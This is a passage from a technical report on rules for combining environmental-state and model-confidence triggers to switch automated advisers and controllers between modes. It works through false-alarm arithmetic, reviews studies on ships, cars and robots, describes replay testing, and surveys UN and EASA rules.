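misses = 0.10 × 0.30 = 3%

When both must fire, the calculation is reversed:

false alarms = 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.1%

misses = 1 − 0.90 × 0.70 = 37%

The table applies these rates to 1,000 encounters, 50 of which need a switch.

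| Rule | False alarms | Missed switches | Share of switches that are justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental-state trigger alone | 19 | 5 | 70% |
| Confidence trigger alone | 48 | 15 | 42% |
| Either suffices | 66 | 1.5 | 43% |
| Both must fire | 1 | 18.5 | 97% |

The "either" rule prevents 3.5 more misses than the environmental-state trigger alone, but adds about 47 false alarms. It is worthwhile if a miss does more than 13 times as much harm as a false alarm, which seems likely for a collision warning. However, this calculation assumes that officers respond equally well to every alert, and they may respond less often when only 43% of the alerts are justified.

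The "both" rule prevents 18 false alarms but adds 13.5 misses, so it reduces total harm only if a miss is at most slightly more harmful than a false alarm. This makes it a poor rule for raising an alarm, but it suits a mode switch that does more harm when made wrongly than when missed.

### Errors with a common cause

The two triggers often use data from the same sensors, so their errors are not independent. Suppose that in 5% of the encounters that need a switch, the tracking computer has stopped updating the other vessel's track. Both triggers will miss these encounters because both rely on the old track.

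If their overall miss rates are still 10% and 30%, and their other misses are independent, the share that both miss is

0.05 + 0.95 × (0.05 / 0.95) × (0.25 / 0.95) = 6.3%

This is more than twice the 3% from the simple calculation. A common cause also makes the "both" rule less effective at preventing false alarms. If radar reflections from waves make both triggers fire wrongly in 1% of the encounters that need no switch, the rule's false-alarm rate rises from 0.1% to about 1%.

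A developer can use recorded encounters to check whether the two triggers' errors are independent. If they are, the confidence trigger will miss about 30% of the encounters that the environmental-state trigger misses. In the example with the old track, it misses 63%.

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) make this kind of check part of the safety argument. Their templates, written for the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, divide a safety monitor into an environmental guard, a health guard and a behaviour guard. The developer has to justify separately how the guards work together. The templates also record "defeaters", which are reasons to doubt a claim. If two triggers relied on the same radar, that would be a defeater for any claim that they back each other up.

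### Letting the surroundings set the threshold or the minimum

The cost rule gave a confidence threshold of 0.95 in a narrow channel and 0.50 in open water. Setting the threshold by the state of the environment avoids many needless interruptions. But the adviser still stays quiet when the confidence score is above the threshold, however dangerous the situation is.

A minimum level of caution removes this weakness. If the designer ranks the modes from least to most urgent, the rule is

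mode = the more urgent of (mode required by the state, mode suggested by confidence)

With only two modes, this is the same as switching when either trigger fires. With three, the designer can limit which modes each signal can trigger. On the ship, low confidence could raise the adviser from routine to alert, but only the time to closest approach could raise it to directive. A false alarm from the confidence score would then make the officer check the radar, but would never produce an urgent instruction.

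The table applies the four rules to the situations from the beginning of the report. The first two rules use a confidence threshold of 0.7 and switch only between routine and alert. Where the state sets the threshold, it is 0.3 in calm situations and 0.9 in dangerous ones.

| Situation | Confidence | Either suffices | Both must fire | State sets threshold | State sets minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
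| Tanker 8 miles off, will pass clear | 0.95 | Routine | Routine | Routine | Routine |
| Fishing boats 9 miles off, changing course | 0.4 | Alert | Routine | Routine | Alert |
| Crossing vessel 5 minutes away | 0.95 | Alert | Routine | Routine | Directive |
| The same vessel, with shallow water to starboard | 0.4 | Alert | Alert | Alert | Directive, without a single recommendation |

Two of the rules leave the adviser silent about a vessel five minutes away because the model is confident. In the last row, the minimum rule needs a second form of directive mode. The tone and the deadline stay the same, but the display lists the competing manoeuvres and the officer chooses between them.

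Under the minimum rule, the system still interrupts the officer about the fishing boats. The designer can prevent that by also making the confidence threshold depend on the state, so that a confidence of 0.4 is high enough when traffic is far away. Neither rule helps when the system's estimate of the state is wrong. An old track can make the required mode too low and the confidence too high, so the age of the track should also be able to raise the minimum.

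### A safety envelope and a measure of model error

Mao, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *SL1-Simplex*, describe a controller for self-driving cars, a system that acts. A complex controller that may not be fully verified normally drives the car. A simple, verified controller takes over when either of two conditions holds:

- The car reaches the edge of its safety envelope and is moving outward. The envelope is a region around the target speeds of the car and its wheels, and it keeps the wheels from slipping too much.
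- The measured uncertainty exceeds a limit. This measurement estimates the forces and errors that the car's physical model leaves out.

The uncertainty measurement indicates whether the model still describes the car, so it serves a similar purpose to a probability that an answer is right, although it isn't one. Its limit is the highest value that normal conditions could produce under the researchers' assumptions, and they cite a proof that the uncertainty trigger therefore never fires in those conditions.

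SL1-Simplex uses a stricter rule for changing the backup controller's model of the car. The controller stores models of how the car behaves on surfaces such as dry road or ice, and it can replace them with one learned during the drive. It does so only if one of the two conditions holds and the sensors also detect a surface for which it has no stored model. The extra requirement makes sense because a needless switch would replace a prepared model with one based on a few seconds of data.

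Mao and colleagues tested the backup controller on a simulated one-fifth-scale truck that drove from dirt and grass onto snow. The controller slowed the truck to 1 metre per second before it reached the snow, then learned a new model from the first two seconds of data there. After that, it kept the truck's speed and wheel slip within limits, which a version that could not learn failed to do.

These runs did not test the rule that hands control to the backup, so the results provide little evidence about the triggers. The design also assumes that sensors detect the driving environment accurately, which leaves out shared faults that would make both triggers fail.

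### Using surprise to trigger a new confidence report

A system can also use one signal to decide when to recalculate the other. In *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment*, Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2024) built such a system for a robot that drives along a planned path. The robot drives itself, but its confidence report is advisory because a human supervisor uses it to decide whether to take control.

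Before setting off, the robot simulates the trip ten times to estimate its confidence in arriving on time and predict a range of positions for every moment. During the trip, it compares its measured position with the prediction once a second and calculates the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. If this probability falls below a threshold, the robot adds any new obstacles to its simulation, runs it again and reports its new confidence.

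For example, suppose the simulations predict that the robot will have travelled 5 metres, with a standard deviation of 1 metre. If it has travelled 3.5 metres, the probability of a deviation at least that large in either direction is 13%. At 3 metres the probability is 4.6%, so a threshold of 5% would trigger a new assessment.

Conlon and colleagues ran 20 trips in each of three conditions, in simulation and with a real robot. The table shows the average match between prediction and observation, where 1 is a perfect match.

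| Condition | Simulation | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's model includes the rough ground | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Rough ground missing from the model | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| Path unexpectedly blocked | 0.08 | 0.26 |

The comparison took about 0.003 seconds, but each new assessment took 46 seconds on average. A higher threshold triggered more assessments, which kept the reported confidence more up to date but used more computing time. A 46-second delay would use most of the 1-minute reserve in the ship's time budget.

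To measure the reports' accuracy, the researchers compared them with the same assessment method run at every step, not with whether the robot arrived on time. The results therefore show that the trigger refreshed the confidence when needed, but not that the confidence was calibrated. In ten demonstrations with a box in the robot's way, the robot reported "very bad confidence", the supervisor drove it around the box, and it then finished the trip on its own. The first author played the supervisor, so the demonstrations don't show how other people would respond to the reports.

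This method could correct one of the main weaknesses of model confidence, which is that the score can stay high when an input is wrong. If another ship turns and the radar registers it, the gap between the ship's predicted and observed positions shows that the adviser's earlier reasoning no longer applies. The method fails if the track has stopped updating, because there is no new observation to compare with the prediction.

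### Estimating where a car's automation will work

*Towards self-aware vehicle automation for improved usability and safer automation mediation* (De Campos, Knauss and colleagues, 2024) describes an estimator that multiplies signals together to predict how well a car's driver-assistance system will work on each stretch of road. The assistance system steers and controls speed under the driver's supervision. The estimator only informs the driver, who decides when to switch the assistance on or off.

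Each condition has a factor between 0 and 1. The factor is 1 for an ideal condition, 0.83 for light rain or congestion, 0.75 for roadworks or heavy rain, 0.5 for a sharp curve, and 0 for a roundabout or a missing centre line. The score is 5 times the product of all the factors. The assistance counts as available at a score of 3.76 or above in the standard setting, 4.95 or above in a conservative setting, and 1.99 or above in an optimistic one.

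Light rain on an otherwise ideal motorway gives 4.15, which is enough under the standard setting. Adding congestion lowers this to 5 × 0.83 × 0.83 = 3.44, which is too low. Multiplication lets minor problems accumulate, which "either" and "both" rules can't do, and a single factor of 0 acts as a veto because it makes the result 0. But multiplication can also count one problem twice, for example if rain causes the congestion.

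The estimator converts the score into time by calculating how long the car will take to reach the next stretch where the assistance becomes available or unavailable. Its results were good:

- On a scale where 1 is perfect (the F1 score), it scored 0.994 for predicting where the assistance was available and 0.981 for where it wasn't.
- Most of its time estimates were within 20 seconds of the actual time, and the rest within about 60.
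- Drivers typically took over 20 to 25 seconds before the assistance became unavailable. The car had notified them 30 seconds before the predicted end.

These figures are probably too optimistic for a new road. The researchers repeatedly corrected the route data, and they caution that they did not aim to show how accurate the estimator would be elsewhere. Live weather and traffic data were unavailable in the car, so the researchers could evaluate those factors only in simulation. The seven drivers, who covered 70 hours, all worked for companies involved in developing safety systems.

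The errors also matter more than the averages suggest. If the estimator predicts that the assistance will end 20 seconds later than it does, a 30-second notice leaves the driver only 10 seconds. Designers who use such forecasts should therefore add the largest plausible error to the lead time.

### Confidence that cannot override a veto

*AgenticJevNav* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to setting a minimum level of caution. Its robot searches rooms on its own for objects such as a red chair. A language model, GPT-6 Astra, plans each move from camera images. Jev, the one-pass decision model, reviews the plan only after a blocked or failed move, or after two moves in a row with little progress.

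A progress trigger thus decides when to ask for a review, and Jev's confidence helps decide whether its answer counts. Jev can choose only from actions that the language model has authorised, and its choice needs a confidence of at least 0.35. The program then makes further checks:

- The goal must not have changed since the request.
- The robot must not have moved more than 0.8 metres or turned more than 35 degrees since it took the image.
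- The request must be no more than 8 seconds old.

A separate detector can also veto forward motion when it finds an obstacle in the camera image or has no recent image to check. No confidence score can override the checks or the veto. Zhang and colleagues state that Jev's confidence is not a calibrated measure of whether the robot has perceived the scene correctly, which is a good reason to limit what the score can do.

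The table shows how many of 60 simulated trials each version completed.

| Version | Trials completed |
|---|---|
| Full system | 44 |
| Jev reviews the plan, but the robot ignores the result | 43 |
| Jev reviews the plan every 5 seconds | 39 |
| No obstacle veto | 39 |
| Language model alone | 31 |
| Language model with fixed rules instead of Jev | 24 |

Zhang and colleagues attribute the gain from 31 to 44 trials to Jev's reviews. But the robot did almost as well when it ignored the reviews (second row), so chance or some other difference between the versions may explain most of the gain. Removing the veto lowered the total by five trials, which could also be due to chance.

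No version was tested without the validity checks, so their contribution is unknown. A real four-legged robot completed 21 of 30 trials with the full system, but Jev was called only nine times across all the trials, and there was no comparison version.

### A test on recorded cases

None of these four projects compared the combination rules on the same cases. A developer can compare them by replaying recordings. For the ship's adviser, the developer would collect radar recordings of many encounters, including ordinary ones. Experts who can't see the adviser's output would then mark whether each encounter needed a switch and, if so, when the decision point was.

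The experts have to judge each alert by what the officer could have known at the time. If the officer in the recording removed the danger by turning early, experts who judged by the outcome could mistake a justified alert for a false alarm.

The developer splits the recordings into two parts, keeping each voyage whole because encounters on one voyage share the same weather, crew and radar. The developer uses the first part to set each rule's thresholds so that all the rules give the same number of false alarms, then replays the second part through every rule, using only the information available at each moment, and compares the results.

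| Measure | How to apply it to the ship's adviser |
|---|---|
| Switches per hour | Count every mode change, and separately count the encounters in which the adviser returns to a mode it has just left |
| Missed switches | Count encounters that needed directive mode but never triggered it |
| Late switches | Count recommendations that appear less than 6 minutes before the closest approach, which leaves too little time for reading and turning |
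| False alarms | Count switches to a more urgent mode in encounters that needed none |
| Calibration within each mode | Compare confidence with the share of right recommendations, separately for routine, alert and directive mode |
| Faulty sensors | Repeat the replay with frozen tracks, wrong ranges and missing readings |
| Unfamiliar conditions | Repeat it with river traffic or another setting that the model's training data did not include |

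The developer needs to check calibration in each mode because an overall figure can hide a serious error in one of them. Suppose the adviser gives 1,000 recommendations with a confidence of 0.90, and 900 are right, so its confidence matches its accuracy overall. If 837 of the 900 recommendations in routine mode were right (93%), but only 63 of the 100 in directive mode (63%), its confidence is far too high in directive mode, where the officer has the least time to check the advice.

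False alarms are easier to judge per hour than as a percentage. If the 1,000 encounters in the first table came from 400 hours of recordings, the environmental-state trigger alone would give one false alarm every 21 hours, and the "either" rule would give one every 6 hours.

#### Adding faults

The developer can introduce faults into the input data to test whether each trigger works when the other fails. If every measured range is increased by 20%, a vessel that will pass at 0.9 nautical miles appears to pass at 1.08, outside the 1-mile limit, so the environmental-state trigger does not fire. The confidence trigger may not fire either, because the positions the model receives are consistent with one another and its confidence may stay high.

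When a track freezes or a reading is missing, the adviser passes the test only if it tells the officer that it can no longer judge the encounter. It fails if it returns to routine mode. The developer should also test the adviser with the confidence score removed, to check that the environmental-state trigger still works.

#### What a replay can't settle

Estimating the rate of a rare failure takes many test cases. If the adviser misses none of 50 encounters that needed a switch, its true miss rate could still be about 6%. Supporting a claim that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 such encounters without a miss. Few shipping companies will have recordings of that many dangerous encounters, so the developer will probably have to add simulated ones, as the designers of ACAS X did.

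A replay also can't show what an officer would do with the advice. The developer should test the best one or two rules with officers in a bridge simulator, and record whether the officers notice each switch, understand its cause and act before the decision point.

### Rules and draft guidance in late 2026

UN Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car within its lane. It has been in force since 22 January 2021, and the United Nations lists 57 parties to it. These systems control the car rather than advise the driver, but the regulation directly addresses how a system should leave a mode.

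According to the introduction reproduced by MarkLines, an active system must manage all situations, including failures, and the driver can override it at any time. When it asks the driver to take over (a "transition demand"), it must also suspend any on-board display the driver was using for other activities. If the driver does not respond appropriately, the system must be able to stop the car.

The regulation also specifies when the system must issue the demand. For a planned event, such as a motorway exit, the demand has to come early enough for the car to stop before the event if the driver does nothing. As with the ship's turn, the latest time for the demand comes from counting back from the event. For an unplanned event, such as unexpected roadworks, the system has to issue the demand when it detects the event.

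According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2021), amendments in force since 4 January 2023 raised the regulation's maximum speed to 130 km/h and added provisions for lane changes and minimal-risk manoeuvres. A Council of the EU document shows that further changes were on the agenda for June 2026.

At that session, on 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted the first global regulation for fully driverless systems. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that manufacturers will need a safety management system and a safety case, which is a structured argument that the risk is acceptable. The rules also include a shared method for validating vehicles, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

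GlobalAutoRegs records that the final edits numbered the regulation 185 and changed its fallback requirements. According to a notification from the United Nations (2026), the regulation takes effect after adoption, on a date given in its text, except for parties that object or choose not to apply it then.

In aviation, the main European texts are still guidance and proposals. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning on 6 March 2024, according to Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*. The paper covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them, so it is closer to the ship's adviser than the car regulations are. EASA treats operating conditions and confidence as separate things to monitor. It asks developers to check whether inputs stay within the conditions for which the system's performance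 is assured, and whether outputs reach a specified level of confidence.

EASA has since proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU's AI Act. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports a three-month consultation on this proposal and plans for a second proposal in 2026 that would complete the rulemaking task. The specifications in the first proposal are not binding unless EASA adopts them.
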